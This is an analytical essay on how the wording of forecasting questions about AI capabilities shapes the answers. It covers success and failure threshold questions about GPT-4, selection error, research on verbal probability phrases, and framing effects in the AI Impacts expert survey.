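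Another prediction was that GPT-4 would miss an odd detail among ordinary ones. Suppose the first review of a café mentions that it is "entirely full of bees" and then praises the tea. A person writing the next review would mention the bees, but GPT-4 would probably write a normal café review.

One respondent in the failure thread held both optimistic and pessimistic views of GPT-4, so the threads did not neatly divide optimists from pessimists. This respondent was about 85% sure that GPT-4 could not recognize a letter or number made out of text characters, yet would not have been surprised if people used it to generate new scientific insights, at least one of which ended up in a paper. We also can't tell from the threads how far apart the two kinds of answer are at the same probability, because different people answered them and the respondents in the failure thread chose their own confidence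 levels.

The failure question also has a loophole, because people can name tasks that a model would fail for lack of equipment. One person suggested that GPT-4 would be unable to brush someone's teeth safely, then noted that it would have no way of moving a toothbrush. A model without a clock has much the same problem when someone asks it for the date. A questioner who wants to learn about ability has to exclude such answers, much as bayesed excluded feats that were merely surprising.

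Later forecasters returned to asking what AI would fail to do. Marcus, in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, predicted that GPT-5 would not drive a car reliably or, without outside aids, beat Meta's program Cicero at the board game Diplomacy. *Interesting AI models* looked for commitments of the form "By 2026, AI won't be able to do X". In another online discussion, someone asked for the easiest thing that language models would still be unable to do at the end of 2030. One forecaster's answers included forging new Dead Sea Scrolls well enough to survive good textual criticism, and writing consistently in the English of Shakespeare's time. The forecaster wasn't sure that these were the easiest tasks, but had picked them because models would "underperform their vibe by a LOT". The failure question favours such tasks, on which a system does much worse than its general level would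 suggest.

### A maximum and a minimum

For any one task, a 5% chance that GPT-4 can do it is a 95% chance that it can't, so asking about success at 5% is the same as asking about failure at 95%. The answers differ because the respondent also chooses the task.

Suppose a respondent gives every task i an impressiveness score sᵢ and a probability of success pᵢ. The success question asks for the most impressive task with a chance of at least 5%, whose score is

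U = max { sᵢ : pᵢ ≥ 0.05 }.

The failure question asks for the least impressive task with a chance of at most 5%, whose score is

L = min { sᵢ : pᵢ ≤ 0.05 }.

The table gives invented numbers for two forecasters who agree about the four most impressive tasks and disagree about the other two.

| Task | Impressiveness | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State today's date | 1 | 4% | 98% |
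| Reverse a short sentence | 2 | 35% | 95% |
| Translate a news article | 4 | 90% | 90% |
| Tutor undergraduates | 6 | 15% | 15% |
| Reach grandmaster on Codeforces | 8 | 5% | 5% |
| Prove a famous conjecture | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Both forecasters answer the success question with Codeforces. Forecaster B also answers the failure question with Codeforces, since everything less impressive has more than a 5% chance. Forecaster A answers the failure question with today's date, so A's two answers are seven points apart.

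When L is less impressive than U, the respondent thinks L is no more likely to succeed than U, so their probabilities don't fall steadily as impressiveness rises. When the probabilities do fall steadily, L and U are both the task with exactly a 5% chance. If no task has exactly that chance, L is the task ranked just above U.

So a wide gap means that the respondent expects uneven abilities, but it is a crude measure. It reflects a reversal only when the harder task has a chance above 5% and the easier task has a chance below it. Forecaster A also thinks that success at reversing a sentence is much less likely than success at translating an article, but both chances are above 5%, so this doesn't affect the gap. A's whole gap also depends on one task. If A had never thought of the date, both of A's answers would have been Codeforces.

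Thinking of more tasks can only raise U or lower L, so a respondent who spends an hour on the two questions will tend to show a wider gap than one with the same beliefs who spends a minute. Since impressiveness scores only rank tasks, it makes more sense to measure the gap by counting the tasks between the two answers than by subtracting one score from the other.

### Expecting weaknesses without knowing where they are

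In *gpt-4 prediction*, the blogger nostalgebraist considered answering the failure question with Morse code. Understanding Morse code was certainly unimpressive, and no GPT model could do it, including the newly released ChatGPT. But nostalgebraist decided not to post the answer, because some larger GPT would presumably learn Morse code and there was no particular reason to think GPT-4 would be too small.

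The essay based this doubt on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. As models grew, their scores rose smoothly on some tests but stayed at zero on others before rising suddenly. Whether a model seemed to have an ability also depended heavily on which test the researchers used, and even on irrelevant details of phrasing.

A forecaster can expect GPT-4 to have strange weaknesses and still be unable to name one at 95% confidence. Suppose they are certain that GPT-4 will fail exactly one of ten modest tasks, but have no idea which. Each task then has only a 10% chance of failure, so none qualifies as an answer. Although the forecaster is sure that GPT-4's abilities will be uneven, there may be no gap between the greatest possible success and the smallest likely failure they name, because the gap measures only the unevenness they can locate in advance.

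This may also explain some of the silence in 2017. A panelist could have been certain that AI would still fail at many simple things in 2019 without being very confident about any one of them.

Nostalgebraist's essay also gives Yudkowsky some support. Nostalgebraist refused to make specific predictions in it, but confidently made a broad one, that GPT-4 would not be very useful. As the essay noted, this was almost incompatible with the dramatic revenue growth that OpenAI expected in 2023 and 2024 and then achieved.

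### Uneven abilities in 2026

The closest recent counterpart to the two questions is a pair of lists by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one, so the harder tasks are forecasts of failure at about 80% confidence. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports how all ten tasks stood on August 13.

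| Area | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Done "in spirit" |
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
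| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |

Cotra had given the math paper a 20% chance and the birthday party 80%, yet AI arguably achieved the paper first. AI's abilities were uneven even within math. Agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the results well enough to write the paper.

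The birthday party may be a weaker example than it looks, because Cotra thought agents might already be able to plan one if someone spent more effort and money than a child's party is worth. Cotra also observed that tasks that are easy to specify, as many of these were, tend to be easier for AI. A list of forecasts can therefore make AI look more capable than it is in everyday work, where much of the difficulty may be finding out what people want.

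Other evidence from 2026 also shows AI much further along in math than in practical work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and, separately, AI's continuing struggle to run a business. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats laundry as the real test for robots, and DeGeurin's *Robots are finally folding towels* (December 2026) describes folding a single towel as one of their trickiest tasks yet.

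But robots have managed some household tasks sooner than expected. Benjie Holson designed a set of these tasks as a challenge for humanoid robots and thought the hardest might take a year or a year and a half. Holson told Scientific American that robots completed almost all of the set within three months.

A small chance of a sweeping breakthrough also affects the failure question. In January, Cotra gave a 5% chance that an AI would outperform the leading human expert in every field by the end of the year. Such a system could presumably organize a wedding, so AI must have at least a 5% chance of organizing one, however badly current systems would do at it. The same goes for every other modest task the system could do. A forecaster with these beliefs can be 95% confident of failure on almost no unimpressive task, and both answers move up toward an AI that outperforms every expert. At 80% confidence,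 Cotra could still name a wedding. For forecasts that run a year or more ahead, a failure question may need a confidence level below 95% to produce useful answers.

### Picking the task one has misjudged

Anyone who answers either question properly has to consider many tasks, and will misjudge the chances of some of them. Those tasks are more likely than others to be chosen as the answer, because a respondent who overestimates the chance of an extravagant feat may name it as the greatest success, and one who underestimates the chance of a simple task may name it as the smallest failure.

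Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for people who choose the option with the highest estimated value. The entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example. Three options each have a true value of zero, and each estimate is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85.

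The same arithmetic shows roughly how much this distorts the answers to a threshold question. Suppose a respondent compares several equally impressive tasks that all have the same true chance, meaning the chance a very well-informed forecaster would give. The respondent's odds for each task are typically too high or too low by a factor of two, and the errors are independent. The respondent picks the task that seems most likely for the success question, or least likely for the failure question, and gives that task a 5% chance.

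| Tasks compared | True chance of the feat in a success answer | True chance of the task in a failure answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 13% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 23% |

With ten tasks, the feat that the respondent thinks has a 5% chance has less than a 2% chance, and the failure they think is 95% certain is only 87% certain. Errors like these push the success answer up and the failure answer down, so they can also produce a gap between the two answers when the system's abilities are perfectly even.

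The problem is smaller when tasks differ in their true chances of success, as real tasks do. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting the simulation in their original paper, confirmed that expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options differ more. The error should therefore be largest when many tasks have nearly the same chance of success, because the respondent's choice among them then depends on small misjudgments.

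Answers to the failure question are probably less accurate. People tend to make intervals too narrow, which makes their answers to the success question more modest and may partly offset the selection error. In the failure question, both errors make the respondent too sure that the system will fail. This is an inference from research on numerical estimates.

Barnett and Besiroglu's bet shows how this error can happen. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet, at even odds, that AI would reach no more than one of them by the start of 2026. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Barnett later found poor reasoning behind almost every choice. One milestone was a 90% score on MATH, a set of competition problems with a reputation for difficulty. When Barnett finally downloaded the problems, he found that about 80% of them needed little more than plugging numbers into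 a known method. Another milestone used a programming test that incorrect programs could pass. The only milestone Barnett still suspected they had judged correctly was a dishwashing robot.

They looked for achievements that seemed far off, but several seemed that way only because they hadn't examined them closely. Their bet is only loosely comparable to a threshold question, because they bet at even odds on the whole list and didn't claim to be 95% sure about each item.

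Yudkowsky has described a similar effect in the history of AI, where the first impressive-sounding tasks that computers manage tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Many people had thought that a world-champion chess program would need something close to general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which mainly showed that a program could play chess at that level without it.

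The same thing happened with Winograd schemas. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the early schemas, that engineers would find tricks for this narrow problem without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, now agree that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. The 2017 panelist may well have judged the task by what a person would need to solve it, and so missed the shortcuts.

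Smith and Winkler (2006) propose adjusting the estimates using Bayesian methods, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism" in their abstract. The adjustment moves each estimate toward what is typical for similar options, and moves less reliable estimates further. A respondent who thinks GPT-4 has a 5% chance of counting words correctly could ask how often new models have mastered comparably simple tasks that their predecessors failed. If the answer is about one in three, 5% is probably too low.

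A simpler check is to show the chosen task to someone who took no part in the search and ask for its probability. The second person will make mistakes too, but those mistakes didn't affect which task was chosen. If they say 20% and the respondent said 5%, the respondent should look at the task again before naming it. Barnett took this second look at the math problems too late.

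## Expressing the chance in words or numbers

In the title of the question, bayesed asks for the most impressive thing GPT-4 "could plausibly do", but in the body asks for something it has "around 5% chance" of being able to do. Someone who reads only the title has to decide how plausible a feat must be, and could reasonably name one they give a 30% chance or one they give a 1% chance.

People disagree about how strong such words are. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that quiz takers split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys a higher probability. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked 43 Norwegian students what probability speakers have in mind when they say it is "possible" that a laptop battery will last three hours. The average answer was 53%. If "could plausibly"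 means roughly the same as "possible", a forecaster following the title would name a feat with about an even chance, roughly ten times the probability in the body.

But those students were judging a sentence someone else had completed. Respondents to a threshold question have to name the feat themselves, and people use the same words very differently when they fill in the outcome.

### Completing a sentence about a battery

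In the standard experiment, participants see a bar chart of how long 100 laptop batteries lasted. The times run from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in half-hour steps; 2.5 hours is the most common, and only 5–10% of the batteries fall at each end. Participants then complete a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last ... hours" with the number that seems most natural. The researchers check how often that time occurred in the chart and compare this with the probability people usually give for the word.

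If "possible" means about 50%, the best answer is 2.5 hours. Juanchich and colleagues gave 50 people this task and two similar ones, about jeans that shrink in the wash and a weight-loss diet. Between 73% and 77% chose the highest value in the chart for "possible", and 76–80% chose the lowest for "certain". Participants could also add "at least", "around", "exactly" or "up to", though hardly anyone used "exactly". Most wrote that the battery would certainly last "at least" a given time and possibly "up to" a given time.

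The lowest value makes sense for "certain", because every battery in the chart lasted at least 1.5 hours. "Up to 3.5 hours" also describes the chart fairly, but it gives only the top of the range, not how many batteries reach it. The tendency to complete such phrases with values at or beyond the end of the range is called the extremity effect.

In this chart, a battery has about a 5% chance of lasting 3.5 hours, so "possible" and "5%" lead to the same answer. A second experiment, with 59 students, shows that this is a coincidence. Half of them saw a chart in which 3.5 hours was the rarest result, and 93% of them chose it as the possible one. The others saw a chart in which it was the most common result, and 87% still chose it. The students chose the end of the range almost regardless of how often batteries reached it.

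By analogy, the title and body of bayesed's question lead to the same answer only if the most extreme feat a respondent takes seriously has about a 5% chance.

### "Can", "will", "likely" and "unlikely"

Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found the same pattern with everyday verbs. Their participants wrote that a battery *can* last 3.5 hours, but that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours. In another experiment, people who read statements with "can" thought the outcome was probable. A speaker may therefore use "can" for a rare result and lead listeners to expect it.

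"Unlikely" leads to even more extreme answers. According to *Improbable outcomes* (Teigen, Juanchich and Riege, 2013), people usually translate "unlikely" or "improbable" as a probability of 10–30%. But when participants in the study saw batteries that had lasted between 2.5 and 4.5 hours, they thought 5 or 6 hours was a better example of an improbable time than the times that 10% of the batteries had reached. They mostly used "improbable" for things that had never happened.

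Official guidelines reserve "likely" for probabilities above about 60%, but *What is a "likely" amount?* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) reports six studies, with 2,228 participants, in which people used the word for the most typical result, even one with a low probability. In the first study, one group gave a range for the "likely" cost of a Norwegian road project and another for the "most likely" cost. Both groups gave ranges about £45 million wide, although the "most likely" range could have been very narrow, while a range that is likely to contain the true cost should be fairly wide.

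Most people also accept these uses in sentences written by others. In *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes*, Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen (2023) showed 86 people the battery chart and asked them which of six sentences were correct.

| Sentence about the battery | Batteries that lasted this long | People who judged it correct |
|---|---|---|
| It will last 1.5 hours | 5–10% | 81% |
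| It is likely that it will last 2.5 hours | 50% at most | 98% |
| It is possible that it will last 3.5 hours | 5–10% | 84% |
| It is very likely that it will last 3.5 hours | 5–10% | 24% |
| It is unlikely that it will last 4 hours | none | 77% |
| It may last 4 hours | none | 12% |

The last two rows describe the same outcome, a battery lasting four hours. Most people agreed that this was "unlikely", but very few agreed that it "may" happen. A question about what GPT-4 is "unlikely" to do could therefore elicit feats that respondents would not say it "may" do.

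### When the outcomes have no order

The extremity effect depends on the outcomes having an order. In another of the 2013 experiments, Juanchich and colleagues used outcomes with no order, telling students that someone had won a car from a collection in which 65% of the cars were black, 20% grey, 10% red and 5% white. Across this and three similar stories, 84% of answers to "It is possible that..." named the most common category.

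"Entirely possible" is perhaps closer in tone to "could plausibly". With "entirely possible", 72% of answers named the most common category, 25% named the rarest, and almost none named one in between. Some people seem to use the phrase to point out that a rare outcome deserves attention, while most use it for what they expect.

Results were also mixed when either end of a scale could count as the top. One story was about how long a letter takes to get from Norway to the United States, where a short time is impressively fast and a long one is a serious delay. When the longest time was the most common, 47% of participants completed a statement containing "possible" with the shortest time, and 40% with the longest.

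This suggests that "most impressive" has a large effect in bayesed's title. If the title had asked only for *something* GPT-4 could plausibly do, many respondents might have named a safe feat, such as translating a news article. "Most impressive" asks them to rank the feats and name the top one. Only the word "plausibly" then keeps them from naming far-fetched feats, and they have to guess how likely a feat must be to count as plausible.

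### The same sentence with a number

In their last experiment, Juanchich and colleagues replaced the words with numbers. Participants completed sentences such as "There is around a 10% chance that the battery will last ... hours". When the sentence said "around 50%", 92% of answers across four stories were middle values. Most participants had chosen the highest value for "possible", which people also translate as about 50%, so stating a number largely removed the effect.

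The answers at 10% were more mixed. Overall, 43% were the highest value and 39% the lowest. In the battery story, two-thirds of people answered 1.5 hours. They had matched 10% to the height of a bar, which shows the share of batteries that lasted *exactly* 1.5 hours. But all of the batteries lasted *at least* 1.5 hours. The time that a battery has a 10% chance of reaching is between 3 and 3.5 hours.

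A threshold question is about reaching a level, so this mistake would reverse the meaning of the answer. It is unlikely when the answer is a task such as proving a theorem, because nobody would think of a model as proving it "exactly", but it could easily happen with scores. "GPT-4 has a 5% chance of solving 10 of these 100 problems" might mean that 10 would be a surprisingly good result, or that it would be a surprisingly bad one for a model that should solve 60.

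People also sometimes pay little attention to the probability they are given. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes software developers who estimated how long tasks would take. Their ranges were equally wide whether the instructions asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence.

The format in which people give a probability can also greatly change their answers. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future) differed by a factor of almost a million between response formats.

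In a threshold question, this kind of confusion would affect which feats people name. Someone might name a feat at "5%" but give the same feat a one-in-ten-thousand chance when asked in another format. This is an inference, and existential risk is probably an extreme case because there are no past examples to count. But many feats of unreleased AI systems have no past examples either.

### Putting the word and the number together

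Teigen compares three published scales that pair words with numbers. A 5% chance is "very unlikely" on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, "highly unlikely" on NATO's, and on the border between "very unlikely" and "extremely unlikely" on the European Food Safety Authority's. None of the three includes "possible" or "plausible".

Writers often put the word first and the number in parentheses, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)". In four experiments, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) compared this format with the reverse order, the word alone and the number alone, in *Understanding ‘Unlikely (20% Likelihood)’ or ‘20% Likelihood (Unlikely)’ Outcomes*. People preferred extreme outcomes, including ones above the highest value in the chart, when they saw the word alone or before the number. Jenkins and colleagues later wrote in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* that the effect did not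 appear with the number alone and nearly disappeared when the number came first.

They suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people complete the sentence with something that has never happened. Teigen describes a study in which this kind of emphasis strongly affected people's advice. Participants read about Marianne, who was considering a new treatment for migraine. When there was "some possibility" that it would help, nearly all of them advised trying it. When it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, only a third did, although people take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30–35%. When the chance was given as a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment.

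An earlier conference paper, *‘Unlikely’ Outcomes Might Never Occur, But What About ‘Unlikely (20% Chance)’ Outcomes?*, found that the mixed format gave more accurate estimates than the number alone, though people still favored high values with the mixed format. So a number alone may not always work best. There is a stronger case for putting the number before any word.

The wording also affects how readers judge a forecaster once the result is known. Jenkins and colleagues told 291 people that a volcanologist had predicted how far a lava flow would travel. The volcanologist called it "unlikely" that the lava would extend 3.5 kilometers, gave this a "20% likelihood", or used one of the two mixed forms. The lava then went further. Participants in every group thought less of the volcanologist, but their opinion fell most after "unlikely" and least after the number alone. It fell significantly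 more after "unlikely (20% likelihood)" than after the number alone.

Readers who see the answers to a threshold question described as "very unlikely" may count each feat that AI achieves as a forecasting mistake, even though about one in twenty is expected to happen.

### When people choose their own phrase

In a 2023 paper, Juanchich and colleagues tested whether people simply like extreme predictions by leaving both the phrase and the number of hours blank: "It is ... that the battery will last for ... hours". Only about 15% of the answers from 114 British residents were extreme values. Most people chose the middle value and called it "likely", "expected" or something similar. The researchers had to discard more than a quarter of the sentences because they made no sense, but later experiments with lists of phrases had similar results.

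In one of these, people who picked "unlikely", "possible" or "certain" chose an extreme battery life 44% of the time, compared with 1% for people who picked other phrases. Only nine people picked one of those three words, so the 44% is very rough. Still, the extremity effect seems to come from particular phrases rather than a general taste for extremes.

Participants predicted sensible outcomes but badly overestimated how likely those outcomes were. In the first experiment, they gave their chosen battery life a 64% chance on average, when the chart implied about 30%. A high probability would make sense if they meant "at least 2.5 hours", but when the researchers asked 91 other people what someone means by saying that a battery will likely last 2.5 hours, 70% chose "about" and only 21% chose "at least". Those who chose "at least" or "at most" did not give reliably higher probabilities.

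A later experiment with 225 people links the error more clearly to the word "probability". Participants could predict a range, and some chose only the most common interval in the chart. They overestimated its probability by about 40 percentage points. When asked instead how many of the 145 batteries in the chart fell into that interval, the same people were on average within about one percentage point of the correct answer, so they could read the chart.

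This matters for respondents who think of a feat first and then give it a probability, as bayesed's option of 1–10% allowed. If they overestimate the chance of whatever they name, a feat they put at 5% may really have a 2 or 3% chance. That would make their answers too ambitious, as the selection error from comparing many tasks does. The inference is shaky, because people in these experiments mostly judged middle outcomes, and nobody knows whether the error is as large for rare ones. Also, more than half of the percentages people gave in Kucharski's quiz were multiples of ten, and almost a third ended in five, so a respondent who writes "5%" may only mean "small".

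### From batteries to AI feats

The participants in these experiments could see the whole distribution. Respondents asked what GPT-4 might be able to do had no such chart, and had to imagine both the feats and their chances. Wording probably matters more in that case, because no last bar shows where the range ends. For the same reason, the percentages for batteries can't predict how many people would answer a threshold question in a given way.

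The experiments suggest how one person's answers might vary. Forecaster B from the previous section listed tasks ranging from stating today's date to proving a famous conjecture. If Forecaster B used words as the battery participants did, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Answer one might expect | Chance the forecaster gives it |
|---|---|---|
| What will GPT-4 be able to do? | State today's date or translate an article | 90–98% |
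| What is GPT-4 likely to be able to do? | Translate an article | 90% |
| What does GPT-4 have a 5% chance of being able to do? | Reach grandmaster on Codeforces | 5% |
| What could GPT-4 do? | Prove a famous conjecture | 0.5% |
| What is GPT-4 unlikely to be able to do? | Something beyond the list, such as proving several famous conjectures | Near zero |

The forecaster's beliefs are the same in every row. The answer to "could" is the least certain, because a forecaster who thinks a 0.5% chance is too small to consider would name the Codeforces feat instead, which is also the answer to "5%". A researcher who saw only the answers couldn't tell whether the forecaster had dismissed the 0.5% chance.

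The purpose of the question may also change the answer. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people said what rent a flat could fetch. They gave the highest price when speaking to someone who wanted to let a flat, but most gave the lowest when speaking to someone looking for a place to live. A person asked what GPT-4 "could" do might similarly give one answer to an investor hoping for a useful product and another to a teacher worried about cheating. Stating a 5% chance instead of using "could" should reduce this difference, although no experiment has tested this with AI feats.

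### Recommended wordings

The main change to bayesed's question is to put the number in the title: "What is the most impressive task that GPT-4 has a 5% chance of being able to do?" The new title is only slightly longer, and readers no longer have to guess what probability "plausibly" means. The battery experiments support this change fairly well, since people who saw "possible" chose the highest value whether that value was rare or common, while people who saw a number mostly tried to match it.

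A question about a score, a speed or any other quantity should say "at least", as in "GPT-4 has a 5% chance of solving *at least* ... of these 100 problems". Otherwise some respondents may look for a result that is rare because it is unusually low. If lower is better, as with errors, the question should say "at most".

It may help to also state the probability as a count, such as "If 100 people each named a task with this chance, GPT-4 should be able to do about five of the tasks." In the experiment with ranges, people judged how many batteries fell into an interval far better than they judged its probability. This is a weaker recommendation, though, because they could read the counts from a chart.

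Anyone who has to use a word from an official scale should put it after the number, as in "a 5% chance (very unlikely)". Leaving the word out is simpler, and also avoids the risk that it might lead respondents to think mainly of reasons for failure.

The question should also use the word "chance" throughout and not switch to asking how sure the respondent is. Teigen reports that people would say "I am 70% certain" that someone will win a race but "it is 60% certain" about the same result. This ten-point difference may not matter much in the middle of the scale, but nobody knows how large the difference would be near 5%, where even two or three points could lead respondents to name a different feat.

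Whoever publishes the answers should keep the number too. If a respondent gives GPT-4 a 5% chance of reaching grandmaster and the report says "This respondent thinks GPT-4 could reach grandmaster," many readers will take it to mean that the respondent expects it. In one climate study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, participants completed a sentence about a "possible" rise in sea level with 45 centimeters, which had a 10% chance in the data they had seen. When asked how probable that rise was, the same participants put it at 50%.

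## Fixing the probability or fixing the date

A forecasting question can fix the probability and ask for the date, or the reverse. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016, AI researchers give different forecasts depending on which is fixed, though in principle the forecasts should agree.

### Two halves of one survey

The organizers write to everyone they can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences or journals. They got 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 they expanded from two publication venues to six and got 2,778. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that in that round they contacted about 20,000 people, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents $50 and had a response rate of 15%. A fourth round in 2024 had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts'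 *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The framing results below are from 2023 unless another year is given.

The organizers randomly assigned each respondent one of two framings for all the timing questions. Half received the fixed-probability framing and gave the number of years until an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half received the fixed-year framing and gave the chance that it would have happened within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Nobody saw both framings, so we can't tell whether any individual would have contradicted themselves. But random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so a large, consistent difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

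The best-known question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the journal version of the 2023 results, published in October 2025, Grace and colleagues report a forecast of a 50% chance that this would be feasible within 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities, and within 34 years when it fixed the years.

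The headline forecast, a 50% chance by 2047, gives the two framings equal weight. Fixed probabilities alone would have put the date at about 2040, and fixed years alone at about 2057. That gap of about 17 years is larger than the survey's most striking change over time, a 13-year drop in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

The effect also appeared in estimates of when machines would be able to do the work of a retail salesperson. The median answer in the fixed-year half was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of people in the fixed-probability half gave 2043 or an earlier date for a 50% chance. The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed the same pattern. While preparing the 2016 survey, AI Impacts (2017) also found it among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, so it doesn't seem to depend on expertise in AI. AI Impacts called the evidence "modest" at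 the time and had not seen the bias in other fields.

### The answers at 10%

A threshold question usually states a probability of 10% or less, so the bottom of the curve matters more than the 50% point. The published curves are of limited use there because they combine and smooth the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the numbers that respondents typed in. The table gives the median answers for two similar events, when machines outperform people at every task and when machines could take over every occupation.

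| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

For tasks, the median respondent put the 10% point at 5 years when the question fixed the probability and at 10 years when it fixed the date. At 50%, the figures were 20 and 40 years. Fixing the date thus doubled the waiting time at both points. For occupations, it moved the 10% point from 40 years to 50, a much smaller proportional change.

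For a threshold question, the same comparison has to be made in probabilities. The fixed-probability half gave every task a 10% chance within 5 years. The other half weren't asked about 5 years, but they gave 10% at 10 years, and a straight line from zero to that answer gives about 5% at 5 years. For occupations, the fixed-probability half gave 10% at 40 years, while a straight line between the other half's answers at 20 and 50 years gives about 7%. So an event that the fixed-probability half puts at 10% would get perhaps 5–7% from the other half. This rough estimate suggests that the framing can matter about as much as whether the question states 5% or 10%.

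Answers also varied widely within each half. When people estimated how long it would be until there was a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 2 to 20 years. When they estimated the probability of this happening within 10 years, the middle 70% ranged from 0% to 50%. In a forum thread with twenty replies, this much variation would easily hide a framing effect of the size found here.

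The effect may occur because the fixed-year question makes it easy to dismiss an event. A respondent who finds full automation absurd can write 0%, and at least half of those who gave a chance for the next 10 years did. A respondent who has to say when the chance will reach 10% can't write "never" as a number of years. Some typed enormous figures instead, which is why the average answer for a 10% chance of full automation was about 508,000 years. Others may have thought they were supposed to name a date within a few decades, and did so. This is a guess, but it would explain why fixed probabilities lead to earlier dates even at the low end.

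The zeros may not mean zero, either. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% to the survey's questions on human extinction stand for tiny fractions of a percent. It is less worried about answers of 5%, since someone who believed the chance was one in a million and wanted to write a whole number would choose 0 or 1. This is mildly reassuring about threshold questions at 5%, and another reason to be careful with those at 1%.

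### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues calculated the 2047 date from respondents' answers, none of which mentioned that year. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year. Each fitted curve starts at zero, rises and levels off toward 100%, and two adjustable numbers determine its shape. They then averaged all the curves year by year and found when the average reached 50%.

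A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. Suppose a respondent gives 40, 70 and 100 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%, like the medians for occupations. A gamma curve through the last two points gives only about a 4% chance at 40 years, so its 5% point falls after the date the respondent gave for 10%.

Adamczewski found this kind of error in the data. When the curve could not fit all three answers, it tended to fit two closely and miss the third. In the worst examples, the missed answer was always the 10% or the 90% one. One person had given a 90% chance at 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

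The fitting method is partly responsible because it minimizes the squared difference between the stated and fitted probabilities, which treats a miss of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. But moving from 10% to 5% halves the chance, while moving from 50% to 45% barely changes the forecast. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor, and preferred either a method that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily or flexible curves that pass through all three points.

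These corrections barely changed the average across all respondents, so the 2047 forecast doesn't depend on them. They matter to anyone who wants to know what a particular person thinks has a 5% chance. Even a curve that fits that person's answers perfectly gives only a guess at this, because the survey's lowest stated probability was 10%. If someone answered 5, 20 and 50 years, a gamma curve that passes close to all three points puts the 5% chance about 3 years away, while a straight line from zero to the first answer puts it at 2.5 years.

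Averaging has a much larger effect on the low end. The next table compares the median and average probability in the fixed-year half, before any fitting.

| Event and period | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every task within 10 years | 10% | 18% |
| Every task within 20 years | 30% | 35% |
| Every task within 40 years | 50% | 55% |
| Every occupation within 10 years | 0% | 6% |
| Every occupation within 20 years | 2% | 12% |
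| Every occupation within 50 years | 10% | 25% |

For occupations, the average answer passes 10% after about 16 years, while the median takes 50 years to reach it. The difference comes from a minority who expect full automation fairly soon. At 20 years, the top 15% of answers are all 30% or higher, and they contribute at least 4.5 percentage points to the average of 12%.

The published forecast gives a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, only 14 years after the survey, but the typical respondent thought a 10% chance was 40 or 50 years away. The 10% mostly reflects a few people who think early automation is quite likely, among many who think it's almost impossible.

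Other ways of averaging give more weight to very low answers. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, one of 1% and 10%, the other of 0.1% and 10%. The ordinary average is about 5% for both pairs, even though the lower forecast is ten times smaller in the second. The geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the two forecasters' odds and takes the square root, gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second.

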